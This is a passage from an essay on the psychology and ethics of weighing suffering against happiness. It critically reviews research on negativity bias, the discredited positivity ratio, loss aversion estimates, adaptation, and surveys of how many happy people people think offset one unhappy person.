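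The ratios they averaged measure different things. The psychologist John Gottman filmed married couples discussing a disagreement. In satisfied couples, positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by 5.1 to 1, while in couples who had filed for divorce the ratio was 0.9 to 1. Robert Schwartz and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative affect in 66 depressed men averaged 0.5 before treatment. Afterwards it was 2.3 in men who had recovered to a typical degree, 4.3 in those who had recovered best, and 0.7 in those who had not recovered. Larsen found in two further sets of diaries that positive affect exceeded negative affect on 73 and 76 per cent of days, and inferred that one bad day has as much effect as three good ones.

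These ratios do not show how much good feeling it takes to offset a given amount of bad feeling. A household that earns three times what it spends is better off than one that earns twice what it spends, although each pound earned offsets exactly one pound spent. Similarly, a happy marriage may contain five kind remarks for every unkind one without needing five to make up for one. To find how much pain counts relative to pleasure, we would need the ratio at which good and bad feelings exactly balance. Larsen describes three good days for each bad one as what it takes to maintain an average level of well-being, which need not be neutral. Schwartz's results do not identify the balance point either. If it lies between the 0.7 of the men who stayed depressed and the 2.3 of those who recovered to a typical degree, it could be 1, as Sidgwick would expect, or 2.

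### The positivity ratio

Larsen and Prizmic's average also included a much more famous number from Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada, who claimed in 2005 that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They said the same limits applied to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Shriver treats their lower limit as the amount of positive affect people need for mental flourishing, and cites it alongside the 3.14 formula as evidence that units of enjoyment and suffering do not have equal weight.

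Losada had watched 60 business teams' meetings from behind one-way mirrors while observers coded what the members said. He then described the teams with equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used in 1963 to model the movement of heated fluids. These equations give either steady or chaotic motion, depending on a number that represents the tendency to flow. With the usual constants, the motion becomes chaotic when this number reaches 24.7368. Fredrickson and Losada associated chaotic motion with flourishing. They subtracted 1 and a "starting value" of 16 from 24.7368, then multiplied by 3/8 to get 2.9013.

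Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, found no justification for applying these equations to emotions. They also showed that the supposed threshold for human flourishing depends on arbitrary choices. One of the constants is 10 only because Barry Saltzman, a geophysicist, picked it as a convenient illustration in 1962. If he had picked 16, the threshold would be about 4.17. The starting value should not be in the formula at all, because it doesn't affect how the equations behave in the long run, but changing it from 16 to 10 would raise the threshold to 5.15.

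Fredrickson and Losada also had data from two samples of 87 and 101 students, who reported their emotions for 28 days. Flourishing students had average ratios of 3.2 and 3.4, and the others had averages of 2.3 and 2.1. These averages fit a threshold of 2.9, but they would also fit one of 2.5 or 3.1. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, estimated that about 36 per cent of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9. They worked from the published figures because Fredrickson told them that the raw data no longer existed.

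Fredrickson and Losada formally withdrew the mathematical model. Losada told The Daily Tar Heel (2013), a student newspaper, that his data on teams still supported a threshold of 3. Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, chose not to defend his mathematics and claimed only that higher ratios are better "within bounds". As evidence of an upper bound, she cites a study of 595 retail employees in Portugal, whose supervisors rated their creativity highest at a ratio of about 3.6 positive emotions to each negative one. Brown and colleagues reply that much of the bend in the curve relating creativity to this ratio comes from using a ratio. When someone's ratio rises from 4 to 9, the share of their emotions that are positive rises only from 80 to 90 per cent. Plotted against that share, the employees' creativity followed almost a straight line.

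Brown and colleagues never disputed the remaining claim, that people with more positive emotion relative to negative tend to be doing better. But this does not support Shriver's argument, because anyone who thinks a unit of pleasure exactly cancels a unit of pain would also expect people with more pleasure and less pain to be doing better.

### Whether "stronger" means anything

Corns notes how much Shriver's argument depends on negativity bias, but thinks psychologists should reject the general hypothesis because nobody has made it clear enough to test. Baumeister and colleagues use more than a dozen measures of strength, including how long people remember something, how well it predicts divorce and how much response it causes in the brain. Some of these measures conflict. For example, they count bad moods as stronger because people take longer to process them, but bad information as stronger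 because people process it faster. Corns argues that if both slow and fast responses are evidence of strength, any difference could confirm the hypothesis or refute it.

Some of the conflict disappears once we specify the task. Larsen and colleagues found that people spotted an angry face among eight others faster than a happy one. In another experiment, people judged whether two digits were the same while a word appeared between them. They took longer when the word was negative, such as "morgue", than when it was positive, such as "serene". Bad things sped people up in the first task and slowed them down in the second, probably because they attracted attention in both. These results support a narrow hypothesis about attention, which Corns would be happy to see tested, but not a law covering attention, memory, marriage and happiness.

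Corns's more damaging objection is that researchers rarely match the good and bad things they compare. If an insult affects a friendship more than a compliment does, the insult may just have been a bigger bad than the compliment was a good. She adds that, without agreed measures, a critic can always explain a stronger effect of bad things this way. *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* (Farsides, 2020) is an interview in which Baumeister answered several such objections. Farsides remarked that nobody should expect four cups of tea to make up for an affair with a partner's twin. Baumeister agreed that his claim assumes equal magnitudes, but said that laboratory studies had matched them. In one, some children got a marble for each correct answer and others lost a marble for each wrong one.

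The marbles lost and gained are well matched in objective size, which makes it harder to dismiss every result as a comparison of large bads with small goods. But this matches the causes of the feelings, not the feelings themselves. If losing a marble upsets a child more than gaining one pleases her, we learn how strongly children react to losses, but not whether being upset makes a child worse off by more than being equally pleased makes her better off.

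Corns also objects that Baumeister and colleagues move between good and bad events and good and bad feelings without noticing the difference. They argue that people need only the absence of bad encounters to feel that they belong, because neutral encounters satisfy the need as well as good ones do. Corns points out that seeing a neighbour hang out the washing may be a neutral event and still give her a pleasant feeling of belonging. If so, the researchers may have classified some good feelings as neutral in the study that seems to show that good feelings add nothing. Baumeister replied to Farsides that people usually know within half a second whether something is good or bad, but this does not answer Corns's objection, because the researcher does the classifying here.

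### Explanations other than badness

Even where bad things have more effect, their badness may not be the reason. Learning that someone is a liar changes our impression of them more than learning that they are kind, but it also tells us more about them. Kathy Kellermann pointed out in 1984 that if this difference in information is the explanation, a very informative good trait should sometimes outweigh a less informative bad one, as when we hear that someone is brilliant but clumsy. Baumeister and colleagues replied that the difference in information could explain only first impressions. Corns thinks it could explain far more, since bad events are generally rarer than good ones and therefore more informative.

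Rarity also makes bad events unexpected. In a two-week study by Wills and colleagues, married people recorded their spouses' behaviour and their own satisfaction. Unpleasant behaviour accounted for 65 per cent of the explained variation in satisfaction and pleasant behaviour for 25 per cent, although pleasant behaviour was about three times as common. Baumeister and colleagues take this as evidence for the power of the bad. Corns would say that insults had more effect because people expect them less from a spouse than they expect hugs. Studying couples who quarrel constantly, and so would find a kind word more surprising than an insult, could help decide between the two explanations.

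Other results may be due to the task the participants were given. James Pennebaker found that students who used more negative words when they wrote about traumatic experiences were healthier afterwards. Corns doubts that negative words would do the same for someone writing about a holiday. The negative words may have helped the students because they suited the subject.

Baumeister told Farsides that if the findings were flukes, chance would have produced just as many showing that good is stronger, and he had looked hard for those without success. This is a fair answer to the charge that the findings are random error, but it is less convincing about bias in which studies people remember and report. Baumeister and colleagues did not search the literature systematically. They began with about a hundred replies to a request they emailed to fellow psychologists, and a psychologist who has seen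 bad outweigh good is more likely to reply than one who has seen no difference. Corns's alternatives are not random either, and would produce the same one-sided pattern.

### Where the bias weakens

When little is happening, people tend to feel slightly good, which psychologists call the positivity offset. John Cacioppo and his colleagues think that negativity bias appears only as events become stronger, because negative feelings start lower than positive ones but rise faster. If they are right, a mildly good event may have as much effect as a mildly bad one, or more, and a single figure such as 3.14 cannot describe both mild and severe cases. Rozin and Royzman accept that there are also many positive biases. For example, people use positive words more often than negative ones and report more good experiences than bad. These biases mostly concern how common good things are, so bad things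 could still have more effect when they occur.

Psychologists have also looked for the bias in evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because they encountered it together with something pleasant or unpleasant. A stronger effect from the unpleasant thing would be evidence of negativity bias only if the pleasant thing was as pleasant as the other was unpleasant. Corns mentions an experiment on flavours by Frank Baeyens and colleagues in which the supposedly pleasant taste was a sugary one that the participants said they disliked. If a taste like that does not teach people to like a flavour, the result is hardly evidence that pleasant things have weaker effects than unpleasant ones.

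People differ in how strongly they react to good and bad, and researchers disagree about which reaction matters more for happiness. Larsen and colleagues measured heart rate, sweating and facial muscle movements while people looked at pleasant and unpleasant photographs. Happier people reacted less to the unpleasant ones but no more to the pleasant ones. Catalino and Fredrickson instead asked people to reconstruct an ordinary Tuesday. Flourishing people got a bigger lift than others from everyday activities such as playing or helping someone, but differed very little from them in negative emotions. Reactions to unpleasant photographs may be a poor guide to how people feel on an ordinary day. Baumeister says that such differences only show that some people are more sensitive to bad things than others. That is reasonable if his law that bad is stronger than good describes people on average,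 but then nobody can infer from it how much pain weighs in one person's life.

The bias may also weaken with age. Older people seem to attend to and remember good things relatively more than younger people do, a tendency known as the positivity effect. Manfred Diehl and colleagues collected 30 days of emotion reports from 239 adults. Among those with the best mental health, the average ratio of positive to negative emotion was 4.3 in young adults, 14.8 in middle age and 26.7 in people of 60 and over. Those ratios mean that about 81, 94 and 96 per cent of the emotion was positive, so the change after middle age was much smaller than it first appears. The ratios fit the positivity effect, but the reason may be that older people have fewer bad days to react to. In a study of 238 patients with advanced cancer, pessimism predicted earlier death among those aged 30 to 59 but not among older patients.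 Optimism did not predict survival at any age.

### Stronger effects and worse experiences

A thing can have a strong effect on someone without making their life go much worse. The word "morgue" slowed people down as they compared two digits, but reading it did not make them suffer. Hurka proposes that attention measures the intensity of a feeling, but this does little to change the point. If a pain takes up more attention than a pleasure, his proposal implies that the pain is more intense, and Sidgwick would already have given it a larger number.

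Memory can make bad feelings seem more important than they were. Thomas and Diener compared people's diaries with their later estimates of how often they had felt good and bad. People underestimated how often they had felt good, but not how often they had felt bad. Someone who relies on memory to decide whether a holiday was worth the arguments may therefore undercount its pleasures.

The study that best matched good and bad feelings in strength measured their effect on prejudice. Esses and Zanna put people into good, neutral and bad moods by having them write about events in their own lives. The three groups averaged 1.79, 0.69 and −0.49 on the mood scale, so the good and bad moods were about equally far from the neutral one. Only the bad mood significantly changed people's stereotypes of other ethnic groups. This is good evidence that bad moods affect judgement more than good ones. But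 thinking worse of strangers is not the kind of additional harm to the person in the bad mood that people have in mind when they claim that suffering and happiness differ in weight.

The diaries are more relevant because they record how people felt. They suggest that bad events cause more suffering, or longer suffering, than comparable good events cause happiness. This is compatible with giving equal weight to equal amounts of pain and pleasure. Suppose, in line with what David and colleagues found, that a good event adds three units of pleasure, while a bad event adds three units of pain and removes two units of pleasure. By Sidgwick's sums, the bad event lowers welfare by five and the good event raises it by only three, even though a unit of pain weighs the same as a unit of pleasure. Or suppose that a pleasure and a pain are equally strong, but the pain lasts twice as long, as Larsen's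 study of duration suggests. The pain then does twice as much harm as the pleasure does good, because there is twice as much of it. Preventing bad events might therefore improve people's days more than arranging good ones.

One of Larsen's analyses used people's average daily positive and negative affect to predict their answers to questionnaires about their overall well-being, and negative affect got about three times as much weight. This is the closest the research comes to measuring how heavily pain counts in well-being. The figure compares standard deviations, though, so the ratio for equal amounts of feeling could be higher or lower. The questionnaires also ask people to judge their lives, and their judgments depend on what comes to mind. If a woman remembers her bad days more accurately than her good ones, she will rate her month lower than her daily reports would imply, and the analysis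 will attribute to her bad feelings some of the weight that comes from her memory.

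## Gains, losses and adaptation

Psychologists often study negativity bias by comparing losses with gains, as in the experiment with marbles. But a loss is a change for the worse, and people can become worse off without suffering. The table shows two gains and two losses, each of two units of welfare, on either side of the neutral point.

| | Above the neutral point | Below the neutral point |
|---|---|---|
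| Gain | +6 to +8: more happiness | −8 to −6: relief |
| Loss | +8 to +6: less happiness, no suffering | −6 to −8: worse suffering |

A contented man whose football team loses a match might fall from +8 to +6, which is a loss but not suffering. A burn patient whose pain eases from −8 to −6 has gained something but is still suffering.

Extra weight on losses distinguishes the rows of the table, and extra weight on suffering distinguishes its columns. If losses count double, the man's fall is as bad as a four-unit gain would be good, and the patient's relief gets no extra weight because it is a gain. If suffering counts double, her relief is worth four units of happiness, and his fall counts for only two. So even if people do weigh losses more heavily than gains, it doesn't follow that suffering outweighs happiness.

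The man may also feel a pang of disappointment, which is a bad in Woodard's sense even if his evening is pleasant overall. To find out how much such pangs matter, psychologists have to measure feelings, but most research on losses measures choices.

### Loss aversion in bets

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight in a choice than a gain of the same size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it a central part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge each outcome as a change from a reference point, usually what they already have.

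The coefficient of loss aversion, λ (lambda), is the number by which a person in effect multiplies a loss before comparing it with a gain. Suppose a woman can bet on a coin toss, winning G dollars or losing L dollars, and both sums are small enough that she values every dollar equally. She accepts the bet if G is greater than λ × L. If λ is 1, she will risk $100 for an even chance of winning $101. If λ is 2, she will risk $100 only if she could win more than $200. If λ is less than 1, she is loss tolerant, and may accept a bet even when she could lose more than she could win. The calculation does not depend on how happy she is, so a person enjoying a holiday and a person with a migraine could have the same λ.

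For years, many economists assumed that λ, the weight people give to losses relative to gains, was 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman reported this median in 1992, after asking 25 graduate students to choose between hypothetical lotteries. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. By that estimate, the average person would need an even chance of winning about $196 to risk losing $100. The raw estimates vary widely. In a 2021 version of the paper, their median was 1.69, and about 6 per cent were 1 or lower.

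Other meta-analyses have found smaller effects. One of consumers' choices between brands put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, and one that re-analysed the raw data from 17 articles on gambling put it at 1.31. The newest estimate, from a 2025 re-analysis of the 607 estimates by Eldad Yechiam and a colleague, is lower still. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that λ was only 1.07 when the possible gains and losses were equal in size and did not appear in order, which was not significantly different from no loss aversion.

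The order and range of the bets matter because people judge a sum partly by the other sums on offer. In experiments where possible gains ran up to $40 and possible losses only to $20, people seemed loss averse, but the effect disappeared when the two ranges were the same. When the ranges differ in this way, a $15 loss is among the largest losses on offer, while a $15 gain is below the middle of the range of gains. Replications of a 2020 defence of loss aversion fit this explanation. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The replicators got the original result with the original method, but they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 people, where gains and losses were symmetrical and in random order.

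How people weigh losses against gains also depends on whom researchers ask. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 people in the US a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. Sixty per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of 437 undergraduates. A panel of 87 experts had predicted that about 30 per cent of each group would accept, and only a tenth of the experts would have taken the bet themselves. Fondness for gambling alone does not explain the public's choices, since only 39 per cent preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Across three surveys of 3,000 people in total, about half were loss tolerant.

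Chapman and colleagues' results make it hard to treat λ as a measure of how much suffering counts. If λ measured that, happiness would count for more than suffering among half of Americans, but for less among most students. The differences in λ more likely arise because some people think more about what they might win and others about what they might lose. Chapman and colleagues also found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a recent financial shock, so tolerating losses does not seem to protect people from incurring them.

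Researchers can easily treat evidence about choices as evidence about feelings. Arioli, Cattaneo and Canessa (2026), in *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness*, cite the usual loss-aversion estimate of about 2 and take it to suggest that losses have roughly twice the subjective impact of equal gains. But a person who refuses a bet is guessing how losing would feel, and may be wrong.

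### How losses feel

People are usually right about whether an event will make them feel good or bad. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), they are much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel, and tend to overestimate it. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether this overestimation could explain loss aversion.

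In one experiment, 54 people took part in a guessing game. Some played it themselves, starting with $5, and the researchers arranged for each of them to finish either $4 up or $4 down. Others watched a computer play and predicted how they would have felt. Those asked about losing expected a bigger change in their happiness than those asked about winning. The actual losers were much less unhappy than predicted, and the winners were no happier than the losers.

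In the second experiment, 51 students received $5 and then faced a coin toss that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. They predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as happy as they had expected, but the losers felt better than they had expected at both times. Some students had also predicted what they would think about after the toss. Most of those who lost had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but they more often thought about the $2 they still had.

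The $2 is also a weakness of the experiment, because people who lose part of their wages have no such consolation. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to regard money they receive as their own, and that their participants could have foreseen the consolation but did not. This is a fair defence of their claim that people mispredict their feelings, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that losing hurts no more than winning pleases. The first experiment had 25 players, too few to reveal a modest difference, and a few dollars may have had little effect on anyone. The researchers accept that losing thousands of dollars might have more emotional impact than winning a similar sum, though probably less than people expect.

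A larger difficulty in applying the result to suffering is that the losers felt better because they reinterpreted what had happened. Someone who loses $3 can think of themselves as still $2 up, but a toothache is much harder to reinterpret. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust people's predictions about disappointments, but only a weak reason to distrust what they say about bodily pain.

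Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reviewed evidence that how happy people are after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse they were when they chose. They add that people with generalized anxiety disorder avoid risk more than others but are no more loss averse.

People may also refuse bets because waiting for the result would be unpleasant. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people dread possible losses more than they savour possible gains. If a $100 coin toss will be settled next month, strong dread in the model makes the bet less attractive, just as a high λ does, so we cannot tell from a refusal alone which is responsible. Someone who knows he would soon get over losing $100 may still sensibly refuse the bet to avoid a month of worry. His choice is then evidence about the suffering caused by worry rather than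 by the loss.

### Falls in income and recessions

Losing a few dollars in a laboratory is different from losing a tenth of one's income. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) used a German and a British survey that each followed the same people from year to year. The 28,723 participants in the German survey rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 between 2001 and 2009. The 20,570 in the British survey reported symptoms of distress between 1998 and 2007.

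The researchers measured income on a logarithmic scale, because £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. On this scale, a fall from $50,000 to $45,000 is the same size as the rise back to $50,000. They also adjusted for changes in health, employment and household membership, which might affect both income and satisfaction. In Germany, a one-unit rise in log income, which they describe as roughly a doubling, went with a rise in life satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations, while an equal fall went with a drop of 0.11.

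The ratio of about 2 holds only for a change of that size, because part of the drop, 0.014 standard deviations, came with any loss of income, however small. By their equation, a fall from $50,000 to $45,000 would lower satisfaction by about 0.024 standard deviations, while the rise back to $50,000 would add only about 0.006. The drop is about four times the rise, but both are tiny, at about 0.04 and 0.01 of a point on the 0 to 10 scale.

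The British results are more one-sided. A one-unit fall in income was associated with a 0.03 standard deviation increase in distress, while rises made no significant difference. The questionnaire counts up to twelve symptoms, such as feeling worthless or depressed, and the average score was 1.88. Someone with no symptoms cannot score lower after a pay rise, even if it makes her happier. Some of the difference between gains and losses may therefore arise because the questionnaire measures distress but not happiness.

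De Neve, Ward, De Keulenaer and colleagues (2018), in *The asymmetric experience of positive and negative economic growth*, compared whole economies using polls from more than 150 countries, a survey of 2.3 million Americans, and European surveys covering four decades. Well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth. A 2015 version of the paper reports the same for both life satisfaction and feelings, so the result does not depend only on how people judge their lives.

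If well-being is exactly twice as sensitive to economic shrinkage as to growth, a year in which the economy shrinks by 2 per cent cancels the well-being gained over two years of 2 per cent growth, even though the economy is still about 2 per cent larger than when it started. Boyce and colleagues similarly conclude from household incomes that small, stable increases may be better for people than faster but riskier growth.

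National figures are harder to interpret than household ones because recessions and booms spread their effects differently. A boom might raise most people's pay slightly, while a recession of the same size might leave most people's pay unchanged but put a few people out of work. Those few may become miserable, and many others may worry about losing their jobs too. People may then not be reacting more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, because an unemployed worker loses far more than anyone gains in the boom.

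Even the German figures, which compare equal changes in income, are not evidence that suffering has extra weight. Income mostly falls and rises for people who say they are fairly satisfied, since the average rating was 6.9 out of 10. Equal changes in money may change their welfare unequally, as with losing and winning $100, and Sidgwick's sums already include that difference.

### Expectations and contrast

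The reference point in prospect theory can be what people expected, or what might have happened, rather than what they have now. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose between guaranteed sums and gambles, and to rate their happiness every two or three choices. Happiness depended less on how much people had won than on whether they were doing better than expected. The researchers later got similar results from 18,420 people playing a version of the task on their phones.

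In one of the gambles Rutledge and colleagues illustrate, a player either wins 65p or loses 36p. If the chances are equal, the player should expect 14.5p on average, so winning is 50.5p better than expected and losing is 50.5p worse. Their equation has a single weight for surprises, so it predicts that these two outcomes will change the player's happiness by equal amounts in opposite directions. It explained people's ratings better than several alternatives did, after the researchers allowed for complexity. For stakes this small, they did not need to give bad surprises more weight than good ones.

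People also compare an outcome with others of the same kind. Losing $10 feels less bad to someone who might have lost $100, and winning $10 feels less good to someone who might have won $100. Psychologists call this hedonic contrast. In eight studies with 4,999 people, Voichek and Novemsky (2021, *Asymmetric hedonic contrast*) found that contrast affects feelings about bad outcomes more than feelings about good ones, whether those feelings are predicted or experienced.

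Voichek and Novemsky found that high reference points make bets with gains and losses more attractive, because contrast with the reference point weakens losses more than gains. As an invented example, suppose that a loss of $10 considered alone feels like −10 and a gain of $10 feels like +8, so an even bet between them is unattractive. If people compare both sums with $100, and the contrast weakens the loss by 40 per cent but the gain by only 20 per cent, the loss feels like −6 and the gain like +6.4. The same bet is then slightly attractive.

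Having a high reference point in this sense means comparing a loss with a larger loss, or a gain with a larger gain, which is different from having high hopes. Losing $10 would probably feel worse to someone who had been confident of winning $100, because by the equation of Rutledge and colleagues the result is much further below what she expected. So expectations can soften a loss or make it feel worse, depending on what the person expected. The heat experiment by Leknes and colleagues is an extreme example of softening, in which volunteers who had expected intense pain rated moderate pain as pleasant.

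According to Voichek and Novemsky, the asymmetry arises because people pay more attention to reference points when they evaluate bad outcomes. When the researchers drew people's attention to the reference points, the asymmetry disappeared. This is a good reason not to treat a ratio such as 2 to 1 as a fixed fact about how loss and gain feel, since the ratio can change with what people notice.

### Getting used to good and bad things

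Contrast affects how an event feels at the time, and adaptation affects how long the feeling lasts. People adapt when their feelings return towards their usual level even though the change that caused them, such as a bigger house or a bad knee, is still there. The hedonic treadmill is the idea that people always drift back in this way.

Rutledge and colleagues found a rapid form of adaptation in the laboratory. Over 150 choices, people in the scanner went from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their average happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, which was not a significant change. In the equation, each win loses about 39 per cent of its influence with every further choice, so £1 won five choices ago has only about 8 per cent of the effect of £1 won just now. They suggest that the same process could produce a hedonic treadmill in life, if people keep updating what they expect. But feelings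 that fade within minutes of winning £1 are weak evidence about how people feel years after losing a leg or winning a fortune.

People seem to underestimate how well they will recover from bad events. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) write in *Affective forecasting* that people tend to overestimate how strong their future feelings will be and how long those feelings will last, partly because they forget that other events will also occupy their minds. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened, especially when it is bad. A man who expects to be miserable for years after a divorce may find within months that he has a convincing explanation of why the marriage had to end.

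People who recover from bad events sooner than they expected do not necessarily get over them faster than good ones. Someone might expect to take five years to recover from a divorce, recover in two, and lose the delight of a new marriage after one. In Larsen's diary study, bad feelings took longer to fade than good ones, but only by several hours. To compare how people adapt to lasting changes, researchers would have to follow them for years before and after good and bad changes that were equally large at first, and it is hard to say which good event is as large as a divorce.

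Another difficulty is that the equation Boyce and colleagues used for the German income data cannot show whether people adapt to rises and falls in satisfaction at different speeds, because it uses the same percentage for both. It carries only about 23 per cent of one year's satisfaction over into the next, which implies fast adaptation. A drop of 0.11 would shrink to about 0.025 after a year, unless something else kept satisfaction down.

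Suppose people adapt more slowly to bad conditions than to good ones. A promotion raises a woman's welfare by 8 in the first year, and the effect halves each year after that. A back injury lowers her brother's welfare by 8 in the first year, but the effect shrinks by only a quarter each year. If both effects kept fading at these rates, the promotion would add 8 + 4 + 2 and so on, for a total of 16, while the injury would subtract 8 + 6 + 4.5 and so on, for a total of 32. The injury would do twice as much harm as the promotion did good, although their effects were equal in size in the first year.

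This is a difference in duration, not in weight, because Sidgwick's sums already include how long a feeling lasts. Doubling the figure for the injury because the pain fades slowly would count its duration twice. If someone asks the brother how many promotions would make up for his back, he may well say two, and a psychologist could wrongly conclude that he gives pain more weight. To avoid this, the psychologist would have to ask him about equal periods, such as a year of the pain and a year of equally strong pleasure.

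In practice, slow adaptation to bad conditions would still be an important reason to relieve them. How important would depend on the condition, because the benefit of relief depends on how the person would have felt without it. If an operation brings the brother from −8 to 0, it benefits him by 8 units in the first year. If he would have adapted to the pain and reached −2 after several years, the benefit is only 2 by then. His gladness at being cured may fade much sooner, since people take their health for granted, as Schopenhauer noticed. But he is still free of the pain after the gladness fades, whereas his sister loses the whole benefit of her promotion when she gets used to it, if pleasure was all it gave her.

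Apparent adaptation may also be partly a change in how people use words or numbers. After a year of severe back pain, someone may rate a pain 5 out of 10 that he would once have rated 7, because he now has a worse pain to compare it with. His ratings would improve even if he felt the same. Someone who has become used to pleasure may likewise rate a good dinner 6 instead of 8 while enjoying it as much as before. If people have only changed how they use the scale, researchers will overestimate how much the suffering and the happiness have faded.

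## How people weigh happiness against suffering

Diary and gambling studies show how strongly people react to good and bad things, but participants don't have to say how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people this directly in *Population ethical intuitions*. The answer is a trade ratio, the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for one unit of suffering.

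The researchers ran nine online experiments with Americans, paying each less than half a dollar to judge imaginary populations. The abstract lists 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for the nine experiments add up to 4,776. The researchers analysed the answers of 4,191 after removing people who failed various checks.

### Three happy people for each unhappy one

In one experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants gave the percentage who would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. The average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone had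 both kinds of experience, and gave the percentage of the time that people would have to be happy. Their average was 75 per cent, so people seem to weigh happiness against suffering in much the same way across different lives as within one life.

Participants may have given these answers because they thought torture was about three times as intense as falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore gave the next participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Zero meant feeling neither good nor bad, and −1 and +1 were barely different from it. They gave four groups different descriptions of how happy and unhappy the people were. The last column of the table gives the ratio participants would choose if they weighted happiness and suffering equally and took "extremely" to mean 100 and "mildly" to mean 1.

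| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Ratio with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | Extremely | 72% | 2.6 | 1 |
| Mildly | Mildly | 65% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Mildly | Extremely | 82% | 4.5 | 100 |
| Extremely | Mildly | 62% | 1.6 | 0.01 |

The ratio was higher when both feelings were extreme than when both were mild, which fits Mayerfeld's view that the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity. The evidence is modest, since the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

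No single weight on suffering fits all four answers. Participants thought 4.5 mildly happy people could make up for one person in the worst suffering imaginable. If mild feelings have an intensity of 1 and extreme ones 100, this implies that happiness counts about 22 times as much as suffering. But they also wanted 1.6 blissful people to make up for one mildly unhappy person, which implies that suffering counts about 160 times as much as happiness. Even if "mildly" means 10, suffering would count 0.45 times as much as happiness in the first case and 16 times as much in the second. Participants took intensity into account, but they did not multiply it by the number of people. Perhaps they started with a rough idea of how many people ought to be happy in a decent world and adjusted it a little.

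### Telling people that the feelings are equally intense

Caviola and colleagues then told participants that the mild happy and unhappy experiences were exactly equally intense, and that anyone in this world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together neutral. Participants still wanted 62 per cent of people to be happy, or people to be happy 60 per cent of the time, which is about 1.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

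Participants disagreed more than these averages suggest. The most common answer was 51 per cent, the smallest whole number that gives happiness a majority, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. This large minority agreed with Sidgwick. The others must have averaged about 67 per cent, which gives suffering roughly double weight.

This survey comes closest to meeting Griffin's objection that unequal trades may only show that someone got the units wrong. But besides matching the two experiences in intensity, it specified that the people in the imaginary world were indifferent to having both, so those people judged one to be as good as the other was bad. A participant who still asked for 60 per cent must have thought either that these people misjudged their own welfare or that suffering counts for more when we judge a world impartially. The second possibility concerns moral value,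 so the result is weak evidence that a pain lowers the sufferer's own welfare by more than an equal pleasure raises it.

### How the wording changes the answer

The researchers' pilot studies also found that trade ratios depended heavily on the wording. One of the researchers reports that the usual question about percentages gave a median ratio between 3:1 and 4:1. When they asked instead how many times bigger the number of extremely happy people would have to be, the median was 8.5:1. The published paper gives average percentages, not median ratios, but an average of 76 per cent is about 3.2:1, so the two accounts agree. Part of the gap between the two wordings may arise because percentages compress large ratios. Going from 3:1 to 8.5:1 raises the percentage only from 75 to 89.

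In another pilot, 172 people imagined pushing a button to create a world in which 10 people generally suffered. The median participant would not push it unless at least 1,000 others were generally happy, a ratio of 100 to 1. A much smaller pilot by Rozin and Royzman produced even more extreme answers. They asked 14 people about a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give somebody else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and the smallest amount of pleasure any of them said would be enough was 800 minutes. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one said no number of people would be enough.

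Some who refused may have held a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness makes up for severe suffering. But pushing the button also makes a person responsible for the pain. Most people think it better for one person to die than five, yet many would not push a man off a bridge to save five others. The 100 to 1 ratio therefore reflects both a judgment about which world is better and a reluctance to do harm, and we cannot tell how much comes from each.

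### Adding one more person

People gave suffering no extra weight when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding a single person. Participants imagined a million people at level 0, plus one more at either +100 or −100, and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. On average, they rated adding the happy person 1.06 points above the midpoint and adding the unhappy person 0.92 points below it. In a follow-up, these distances were 1.64 and 1.62, respectively, when the world began empty, and 0.74 and 0.86 when it already contained ten billion people. None of the differences between the happy and unhappy cases was statistically significant.

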